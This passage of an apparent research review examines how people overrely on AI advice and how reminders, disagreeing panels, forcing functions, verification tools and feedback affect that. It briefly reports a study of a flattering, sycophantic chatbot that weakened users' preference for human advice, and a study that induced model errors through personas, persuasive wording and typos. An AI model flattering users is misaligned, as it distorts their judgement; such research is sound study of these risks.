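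Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also tested disagreement, but had each person make many more decisions. The 348 participants, all in Japan, judged 50 cases each. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of model, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons for their advice.

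The next table covers the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Each cell shows the share of right advice that participants adopted, followed by the share of wrong advice they adopted. Where there were three advisers, "advice" means the majority's answer.

| Task | One adviser | Three advisers, split 2–1 | Three advisers, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 46% / 40% | 90% / 79% |
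| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 31% / 25% | 54% / 58% |
| Dating | 42% / 44% | 37% / 35% | 59% / 68% |

People were much more likely to follow the AIs when they all agreed, and much less likely when even one dissented. But within each column, people adopted right and wrong advice at similar rates. Compared with a single adviser, a split panel lowered the adoption of right advice by 5 to 13 percentage points and of wrong advice by 2 to 11. The disagreement made people less willing to accept advice in general, much as a reminder would.

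Responding to the vote is still sensible if it says something about accuracy. For yes/no questions and independent advisers who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵐ],

where m is the number of votes by which the majority leads. At 70% accuracy, a unanimous panel of three is right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority leads by one vote, so it is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as a single adviser. One dissenter should therefore remove the extra confidence that a panel provides, but no more than that. The participants followed split panels slightly less than single advisers. They may have been right to, because advisers tend to split on difficult cases, where each is less accurate than usual.

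Accuracy improved with three advisers instead of one, from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but it didn't improve significantly on the reoffending task. The gain may come simply from majorities being right more often than single advisers, since people became no better overall at telling right advice from wrong. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one. When the five advisers split three to two, participants became less confident but no more accurate. One of the five people Cheng and colleagues interviewed before building their system similarly said they would look at only three of ten replies.

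A larger panel also makes some disagreement almost inevitable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least two advisers will dissent on about 61% of questions. An interface that warned of every such split would interrupt users on most questions, almost always when the majority was right. Showing the majority's margin would be more useful. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority in an eight-to-six vote still has an 84.5% chance of being right.

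### Errors that come without a contradiction

According to Tsuchiya and Baba's table, participants who had first given the right answer abandoned it in 58% to 79% of cases when a unanimous panel of AIs was wrong, compared with 27% to 51% when a single adviser was wrong. When all the AIs make the same mistake, an interface that teaches people to value agreement can therefore do more harm than one that shows a single answer.

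People may also overestimate how much agreement proves. *A latent dimension* cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related pieces of evidence as independent. Users could easily make the same mistake with five matching replies from one chatbot.

Asking different models is a more independent check. The same paper cites disagreement rates of 16% to 38% between pairs of similarly accurate frontier models on multiple-choice tests. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 16% of questions must have an average error rate of at least 8%, and higher if they share errors.

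Rewording a question may also expose mistakes that repeating it misses. *HACK* (2025) examines errors that models make even though they encode the knowledge needed to answer correctly. The researchers produced these errors by giving models a persona, combining persuasive wording with typing errors, or imitating the way real users ask for help. If a question's wording causes an error, repeating the question may well produce the same error. A neutral version might produce the right answer, but users would still have to work out which reply to believe.

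Developers can also use contradictions to improve the answer before anyone sees it. In a technique called self-consistency, the software samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common answer. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to 85 of 100 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to 5. On the other 10, its answers vary and are right 70% of the time. A user who asks each question once gets about 8 wrong answers, and asking again will expose some of them. If the software instead returns the most common of many sampled answers, it will get nearly all of those 10 questions right. About 5 errors will remain, and asking again will hardly ever reveal them.

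More capable models could likewise make fewer mistakes but repeat the remaining ones more consistently. The user studies above can't show whether this has happened, because they used replies from models released between 2022 and 2024. A current model is much less likely to claim that 213 million is more than two thirds of 430 million, so users will have fewer such errors to notice. Contradictions in long or technical answers are harder to spot without expert knowledge.

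## Experiments on making users decide, question or check

Users can overlook a contradiction in an AI's answer as easily as they can skip a disclaimer. The main alternative to both methods is friction, which means adding a step that users have to complete before they can accept the answer. Researchers often call such steps cognitive forcing functions, a term from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to act on a first impression.

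Experimenters have tried several forms of friction with AI advice:

- **Deciding first:** the user commits to an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise.
- **Delay or request:** the interface holds back the AI's answer for a set time, or until the user asks for it.
- **Questions:** the interface asks the user about the AI's answer or its assumptions, sometimes instead of giving a conclusion.
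- **Partial explanation:** the AI gives some of its reasoning and leaves the user to complete it.
- **Verification tool:** the user can, or must, press a button that checks the answer against evidence.

Like a reminder, a delay can help users tell correct AI answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to think or check. A verification tool can show users directly that an answer is wrong, so its effect doesn't come only from slowing them down.

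### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Most later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

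Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a confidence figure. In the remaining conditions, participants had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click before they saw the suggestion. Each person worked under two conditions.

When the AI was wrong, fewer people followed its advice on which ingredient to remove if there was friction (48%, compared with 64% without it; p = .003). People with friction found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% without friction, but people who had no AI found it in 49%. The three forms of friction did not differ significantly.

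The next table adds the share of right suggestions that people followed, worked back from their overall scores, and the resulting d′.

| Decision | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, no friction | 72% | 64% | 0.22 |
| Ingredient to remove, friction | 67% | 48% | 0.49 |
| Whole substitution, no friction | 46% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Whole substitution, friction | 41% | 26% | 0.42 |

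Friction made people better at telling the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones when they chose which ingredient to remove. When they chose the whole substitution, they followed both kinds of suggestion slightly less and were no better or worse at telling them apart. The choice of ingredient is probably the better test, because all the AI's mistakes concerned it, and people could agree with that choice but prefer a different replacement. Friction did not significantly change overall accuracy on either decision. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss in accuracy on its right suggestions cancelled out a larger gain on its wrong ones.

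Later writers often cite this experiment as evidence that people dislike the friction that helps them. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, for example, reports that participants disliked the interventions. The average ratings were less negative. On a scale from 1 to 5, people found the system more complex with friction (2.95 against 2.64), but their wish to use it often (3.62 against 3.78) and their trust in it (3.72 against 3.91) were not significantly lower. Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. But this is a correlation, and people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to like it less, whether or not friction annoyed them.

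The researchers also split participants in half by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, friction reduced overreliance in choosing which ingredient to remove from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that friction could therefore widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't.

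The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, friction helped both halves find the right ingredient by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower), but only the higher half got significantly better at making the whole substitution correctly. The higher half, which gained more, also wanted to use the system often less when it had friction (3.44, down from 3.75), while friction had no significant effect on this in the lower half.

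### Partial explanations

If friction works by making people think, an incomplete explanation might be more effective than a complete one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

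Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that people benefited mainly from having something to check the answer against, and less from completing the reasoning themselves. Suppose the AI proposes a 12 km route as the shortest, and a full explanation lists the lengths of all the alternatives. A reader who sees one of 11 km knows at once that the suggestion is wrong. If the explanation leaves out half of the alternatives, the reader has to work out the rest and may not bother. On the cost-benefit account of checking, full explanations reduce overreliance more because they make errors easier to find.

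People can check the solutions to both tasks once they see the steps. A full explanation of a medical or legal answer may contain claims the reader can't judge, and it could then make the answer more persuasive without helping the reader check it. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from the explanations.

### Questions about the AI's work

Longer AI outputs give users more to question than a single answer does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 participants doing writing tasks in which an AI produced both a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. A second group answered short questions about how the result would change if the AI altered a key step,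 a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both sets of questions may not have helped and may even have done harm, so more friction isn't always better. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried the different versions, users considered the what-if questions more helpful, so a product team that chose between the two sets by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.

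A smaller experiment found no benefit from reflective questions. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people chose meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six additions, such as an explanation. Each addition went to 18 people.

Showing the AI's confidence beside the user's own significantly improved accuracy (p = .004), but AI-generated questions (p = .302) and asking people to enter their own confidence (p = .674) did not. A chart comparing the user's past performance with the AI's had a borderline result (p = .092), although the paper's summary lists it among the significant improvements. The paper also suggests that the questions and the confidence entry may have made people less accurate, but neither significantly reduced accuracy.

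Accuracy was a poor test of whether the questions reduced overreliance. Counts in the paper show that participants were right about 65% of the time alone and 68% with the AI's suggestion, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Questions that made people more cautious about every suggestion would probably have lowered accuracy even if they prevented some overreliance. Overreliance was common, as 46% of participants who had been right alone gave up the right answer when the AI was wrong. Only 42% of those who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer when the AI gave it.

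In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it.

### When deciding first did not protect people

*When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommended some caution about "small nudge, big effect" arguments for simple forms of friction. Several later results justify that caution. The result least favourable to such friction comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Nguyen and Do gave 151 economics students in Hanoi one multiple-choice question about an English text. The AI's response always argued for the same wrong option. Some students saw it immediately in confident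 wording, and others saw a version full of phrases such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain". The rest answered first and could revise afterwards, some of them after advice on how to approach the text.

| Condition | Students | Right before seeing the AI | Right at the end | Chose the AI's answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer at once | 49 | – | 45% | 35% |
| Hesitant answer at once | 30 | – | 30% | 40% |
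| Decided first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Decided first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 53% |

Hesitant wording made no significant difference. Nguyen and Do suggest that students took the hesitation for intellectual humility and trusted the AI more, but didn't measure this. Students who decided first followed the AI more often than those who saw its confident answer immediately, the opposite of the intended effect.

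I don't think this shows that deciding first is harmful. Of the students who saw the confident wrong answer immediately, 45% were right, compared with 36% of the unguided students who decided first, measured before they saw any AI answer. A persuasive wrong answer is unlikely to have helped, so the groups may have differed by chance from the start. The experiment also used only one question, so anything unusual about that question would affect the whole result.

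Answering before they saw the AI's response gave these students little protection. In the guided group, 14 of 30 were right before they saw it and only 6 afterwards. Students' confidence did not change significantly, so many seem to have switched without becoming surer. In the meal experiment, people could find the neglected ingredient by looking at the picture again. Rereading a difficult passage may not settle the matter in the same way, especially with an argument for the wrong option beside it.

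Clinical studies also give limited support for friction. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 participants in which three forms of friction failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors didn't have to decide first to benefit from the AI. Doctors working with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

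### A button for checking

An interface can also help users check a claim, which gives them information they lacked. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with a health chatbot that gave all 477 participants false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that each person believed they were helping to test a new assistant and sent it one question from a prepared set. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

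People found the false information more credible when the chatbot answered in a more conversational style. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of intuition or subjective judgement. Yazan (2026) similarly found that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could search the web.

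Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, another had to press a verification button to continue, a third could choose whether to press it, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not lower credibility, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Those who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

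Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it, which is fewer than 60 people if the four groups were about equal in size. They may already have been more suspicious, so comparing them with people who didn't press the button could exaggerate the tool's effect. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to check. But every claim was false, so participants who doubted everything would have appeared to judge perfectly. Participants also rated credibility after one exchange, and a person who finds a claim doubtful may still act on it.

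In everyday use, the people who most need to check may be the least likely to do so. Yazan found that whether users verified answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and that some people trusted them by default. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) varied the features of search answers and found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check, while highly credible sources made them less likely to. The two studies disagree about how much the content of an answer matters, but both found that people tend to check when they already have doubts.

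Checking can also falsely reassure users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians judged whether the sources an AI cited supported its answers. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's advice was right and contradicted their own answer, they adopted it in 77% of cases if they considered at least one source supportive, and in 34% if they considered none supportive. But when the advice was wrong and their own answer was right, they still switched to the advice in 65% of cases with apparent support, compared with 8% without it. They were therefore worse at telling right advice from wrong when they saw support (d′ of about 0.35) than when they saw none (0.99).

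The AI's answers also differed in other ways between the two situations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But the physicians had examined the sources and still found support for wrong answers. A verification tool needs to recognise errors better than the AI does, or at least make different errors. Yazan found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search were not. But people chose where to look, so this doesn't establish that a second AI is the better check.

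### Friction compared with reminders

Liao and Sundar's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, since some people saw a warning icon and others had to check. The results favour checking, but the button gave people information as well as interrupting them. Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with an implicit answer, a form of partial explanation, on the same questions, and neither was clearly better at improving discrimination.

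Comparisons between other experiments are harder to interpret. Buçinca and colleagues used AI suggestions with explanations as the baseline for testing friction, while the studies of partial explanations used suggestions without any. Some experiments counted accepted answers, while others measured accuracy or credibility. The experiments on false health claims and on the reading question included no correct AI answers, so they can't show whether friction makes people reject good advice.

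Experiments on AI advice usually ask participants to decide before they see the advice, and Bo and colleagues did this when they tested a disclaimer. Their result therefore shows what a disclaimer adds once people have made their own decision. A disclaimer might have more or less effect on an ordinary chatbot, which doesn't require that step.

In studies that recorded responses to both right and wrong advice, friction and reminders each did some harm. Friction in the meal experiment reduced overreliance by 4 to 16 percentage points, but it also reduced the use of right suggestions by about 5 points. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer had similarly mixed results. The evidence for friction is somewhat stronger, mainly because the meal experiment's reduction in overreliance is less likely to be due to chance, but it does not show that every form of friction works better than every reminder.

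Reminders take up less of users' time, but they can still slow users down. In a pilot reported in *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), making ChatGPT's disclaimer more visible led participants to take longer to respond and do more to monitor and correct their own work. A designer may want this delay, but friction takes time even when the user gains nothing from it. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can take as long as doing the whole task without AI, which defeats the purpose for someone who asked in order to save work.

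A 30-second wait on every answer adds 50 minutes per 100 answers. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, and the wait lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, the average for the three forms of friction in the meal experiment. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the user accepts 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 and saves up to 80 minutes. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the user saves at most 32 minutes, which is less than the 50 spent waiting. In both cases, rejecting right answers wastes more time.

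Users can also abandon a system that demands effort. One expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says consumers typically do, and expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate friction more readily. The experiments can't test this prediction well because participants were paid or told to finish. Disliking a system in a 15-minute session may be a poor guide to whether someone would switch to another chatbot.

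Designers could reduce the time this takes by adding friction only where an inconsistency cue appears. In the earlier example with independent errors, 18 of 100 answers were contradicted, and these included 9 of the 10 errors. Waiting 30 seconds on each of those 18 would take 9 minutes. If the wait again lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points, it would save up to 29 minutes, nearly as much as waiting on all 100.

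## What happens to scepticism over repeated use

People often use the same AI for months, but most experiments on reminders, inconsistency cues and friction lasted less than an hour. The best evidence so far suggests that, over repeated use, people become more sceptical of an unreliable AI only when somebody tells them which answers were wrong.

### Five conversations with the same assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered those again. Hidden instructions told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right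 half the time, depending on the group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could measure how much its record affected how willing people were to follow it.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 didn't. Both experiments ended with a question that the participant was unsure about. The 420 students in Experiment 3 were randomly assigned to receive this feedback or not. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made the assistant's task harder. About half of these students saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. In Experiment 4, 263 people recruited online got advice from either a language model or another participant, always with feedback.

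The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, unsure participant | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, unsure participant | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, confident participant | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, confident participant | 38% | – | 48% |
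| 3: feedback, hint only | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: no feedback, hint only | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In Experiment 2, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 3, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded slightly more people (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

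Participants did notice some of the mistakes. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer in 81% of cases when it was right and 48% when it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.93). With bare hints there was no such difference, so participants probably picked up on the wrong answers during the discussion. But those who had resisted several wrong answers were no warier of the assistant afterwards. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but 89% still followed the always-wrong assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

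They also conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In Experiment 4, people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. With an AI that was always right, the switching rate rose to 90% by the end, which was not a significant increase.

In Experiment 3, however, feedback also seems to have increased reliance. The always-right assistant persuaded 67% of participants with feedback and 38% without it, a large gap even for groups of about 50 people. One reason may be that feedback showed participants their own mistakes. By design, they had been wrong about half of the questions in the first four conversations, despite being very confident, and only those with feedback found out. Those participants had seen the assistant get all four questions right while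 they got two. It was sensible for them to follow it on the last question, but the assistant was wrong this time, so the 67% counts as overreliance.

Feedback changed how readily people accepted advice, but there is little sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the last question of Experiment 1, participants accepted 82% of wrong answers and 76% of right ones, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. In the threshold model, four rounds of feedback change the user's estimate of the AI's overall accuracy, just as a reminder might, but give no information about the fifth answer.

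Every participant in Experiments 1 and 2 was told that "the advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the warning helped. Reliance on the always-wrong assistant could still stay close to 90% after this single warning. In Vicente and Matute's easier task, by contrast, the effect of a single warning didn't fade significantly during the session.

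### What users can learn without feedback

People who don't know whether an AI was right often judge it by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin found in an earlier experiment. This can work if they know the subject. Suppose a user is right with probability h on yes/no questions, the AI is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

hp + (1 − h)(1 − p).

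If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, a user who is right 90% of the time will see their agreement with it fall from 82% to 66%. For a user who is right 60% of the time, agreement falls from 58% to 54%, which is hard to notice. If the user is only guessing, agreement stays at 50% however accurate the AI is. People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them are therefore worst at judging it on the questions where they most need its help.

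Jones and colleagues' participants initially answered about 49% of the questions correctly, so they could have learned almost nothing about the assistant's accuracy from whether it agreed with them. The researchers also made the assistant agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its accuracy. Users may learn more in fields that they know well. In two older studies that Jones and colleagues describe, people learned without feedback which advisers were more accurate. In one of them, the advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and people can recognise a wildly wrong date even if they don't know the right one.

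Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. Someone who asks 20 questions a day gets about 12 wrong answers a month from an AI that is right 98% of the time. If they eventually learn the truth about one answer in 20, they will discover a mistake roughly once every seven weeks. People will notice obvious mistakes sooner, but those are the least likely to mislead them.

Experienced users may also react less to each mistake than participants in a short experiment. Suppose people estimate an AI's accuracy by the share of answers they remember as right. Four mistakes in a row would lower the estimate from 80% to 44% for someone who remembers four right answers out of five, but only from 95% to 91% for someone who remembers 95 out of 100. Results from five conversations with an unfamiliar adviser could therefore overstate how quickly feedback makes regular users sceptical.

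### When feedback raises trust

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested feedback with an AI that was usually better than its users. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated how likely speed daters were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's. Some learned after each case what the couple had decided. The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate. Bo and colleagues used the same measure for the jars of beans.

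Feedback increased the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, a larger and more reliable effect than explaining the AI's predictions had. The accuracy of people's estimates improved much less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and an insignificant 0.05 in the second.

Exploratory analyses suggest why accuracy lagged behind. Feedback made people go past the AI's number more often (21% of cases against 8%) and move in the opposite direction more often (7% against 3%). Both extreme responses tended to make estimates worse. When people had moved towards the AI's advice and then learned that their own first estimate was closer, they gave the AI less weight on the next case, and their error on that case tended to be larger. People without feedback showed no significant drop in the weight they gave the AI, since they couldn't know that the advice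 had made their estimates worse.

Some of these users were probably reacting to bad luck. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 30% chance of a second date, the user says 60%, and the couple do want to meet again. The feedback makes the AI look worse than the user, but if the AI's estimates are good, three in ten such couples should want a second date. In tasks like this, a single outcome is poor evidence that the advice was bad, and a user who reacts strongly to it may reject better advice next time.

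Ahn and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, because feedback gives people reasons to distrust an assistant that is always wrong and mostly reasons to trust a good one. A designer who adds feedback to a highly accurate product should therefore expect users to rely on the product more, including when it is wrong.

### Whether an early error causes underreliance

Letting users see the AI fail at the start may help them remember that it can be wrong, but it also risks making them reject good advice later. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. An earlier study by the 2020 paper's team also found evidence that good and bad first impressions of a system can affect how much people rely on it.

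Experiment 4 in Jones and colleagues' paper shows a similar effect within a session. People whose AI adviser had been right only half the time accepted its last answer in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for an adviser with a perfect record. About half of these last answers were right, so the poor record probably led people to reject some good advice. Their scepticism was still reasonable, because an adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than guessing.

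In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated AI, learned the correct diagnosis after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When it was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% at other times. If these figures are treated as a simple split between high and low trust, d′, a measure of how well the doctors told correct diagnoses from wrong ones, is about 0.9 in both cases. This is only a rough comparison, since moderate trust falls into both of the "other" groups, but it suggests that doctors with lower trust rejected more of the AI's diagnoses, right or wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

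None of this establishes that an early error has a lasting effect. Doctors may have trusted the AI less for many reasons, including their own skill, and the effect Ahn and colleagues found concerned only the next case. An experiment on lasting effects would have to show people the same number of errors at different points, then test days later how they respond to right and wrong advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes work by Kahr and colleagues in which the timing of errors affected trust over a series of legal decisions, but trust during the series is not the same as appropriate reliance later.

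### Studies that last for weeks

Several recent studies followed people over repeated sessions, but they mostly measured how people felt about the AI or how they talked to it. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that, over successive sessions with a chatbot, participants in every condition came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. These results give no sign that familiarity alone makes people wary, though they don't show that participants accepted more wrong answers.

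*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closer to testing whether practice has lasting benefits. Participants discussed misinformation with an AI at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four. They did better while they had the AI's help, but their own reasoning in the conversations didn't improve over the month. Independent thinking made up 6.3% of their behaviour at the start and 7.2% at the end, which was not a significant change. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Questioning of the AI rose from 12.8% at the start to 17.7% at two weeks, then fell slightly to 15.6% at four.

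If the AI's corrections were sound, agreeing with them more often was an improvement, not necessarily a sign of overreliance. Disappointingly, a month of conversations about false claims did not make people reason more independently.

People may also return to an AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to talk about personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group with no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, not to becoming more certain. A reminder that the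 AI can make factual errors does not address either of these reasons.

De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals grew to trust an AI planning system over time, although they recognised that it was imperfect. Consistency and transparency mattered to them as well as performance. Their trust could be appropriate, since experts who know where a system fails can rely on it elsewhere.

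No published study appears to have given people a reminder or an inconsistency cue for several weeks and separately counted how many right and wrong answers they accept. De Jong notes that researchers have also tested reflective prompts and friction mainly in single sessions. People may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they dismiss repeated security warnings. De Jong adds that people who reflect only when the software prompts them may lose the habit of reflecting on their own, and so may not reflect at all if the prompts disappear.

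### Cues that appear only when users rely too much

A designer can reduce repetition by showing a warning only to users who seem to be relying on the AI too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this idea in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, using a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a picture themselves. The drone's automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a storm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%.

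To detect overreliance without asking people how much they trusted the drone, the software compared how likely the automatic inspection was to succeed with how likely the person was to succeed alone. During the storm, the person was more likely to succeed, so the software counted each choice of automatic inspection as a sign of overreliance. It gave a cue if the person had just made this choice and had also made it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea."

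Everyone could also see a constant display of the drone's current reliability. Without a cue, people hardly reacted to it, inspecting 15% of checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. With the written cue, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other cues also led to significant increases, but smaller ones.

During the storm, accuracy was 72% with the written cue and 60% without any cue. Accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups, but people with the written cue were significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). Switching to manual inspection would produce about the same gain in accuracy. People were right about 86% of the time during the storm when they inspected a road themselves, so someone who did this at 63% of checkpoints and used the drone at the rest should score about 73%.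 The cue probably worked by making people take over from a failing system, which would explain the gain even if they got no better at spotting the system's individual errors.

As the written cue led people to stop relying on the drone, the share who received it fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. But the cartoon drone cue still appeared to 63% of its group at the fifteenth checkpoint, so people don't necessarily heed a cue just because it is adaptive.

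The experiment lasted less than ten minutes and lost 78 of its 194 participants (40%), who steered the drone off course and reached too few checkpoints. The remaining groups had 18 to 29 people each. More importantly, the researchers controlled the drone's accuracy and could reasonably assume that people would beat it in the storm. A chatbot would have to estimate how likely it and the user each are to be right on every kind of question. If it could do that well, it could warn users about the questions where it was weak.

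Later systems instead detect the problem by comparing two estimates. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for AI systems, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the difference exceeds a set threshold in either direction, it warns the user and sends an instruction to the language model. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another system, Pred-RC, which predicts how likely the user is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue.

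In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong when a participant rated their trust at 9 or 10, and reasons in favour of its answer when the rating was 4 or lower. In one experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with a small language model from 2024, half of them with these additions. The additions lowered overreliance from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high, and underreliance from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low.

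In another experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance. Reasons against the AI's answer helped less when people saw them every time, and when the AI was overconfident, seeing them every time left high-trust users worse off than seeing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine the reasons less closely when they always appear, which would be an early sign of habituation.

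An intervention can change how much people trust the AI, and so change which people and questions are counted in the moments of high or low trust. Part of the difference between the groups in these comparisons could come from this sorting. Results across all disagreements avoid this problem, and they also improved in most cases, but by less.

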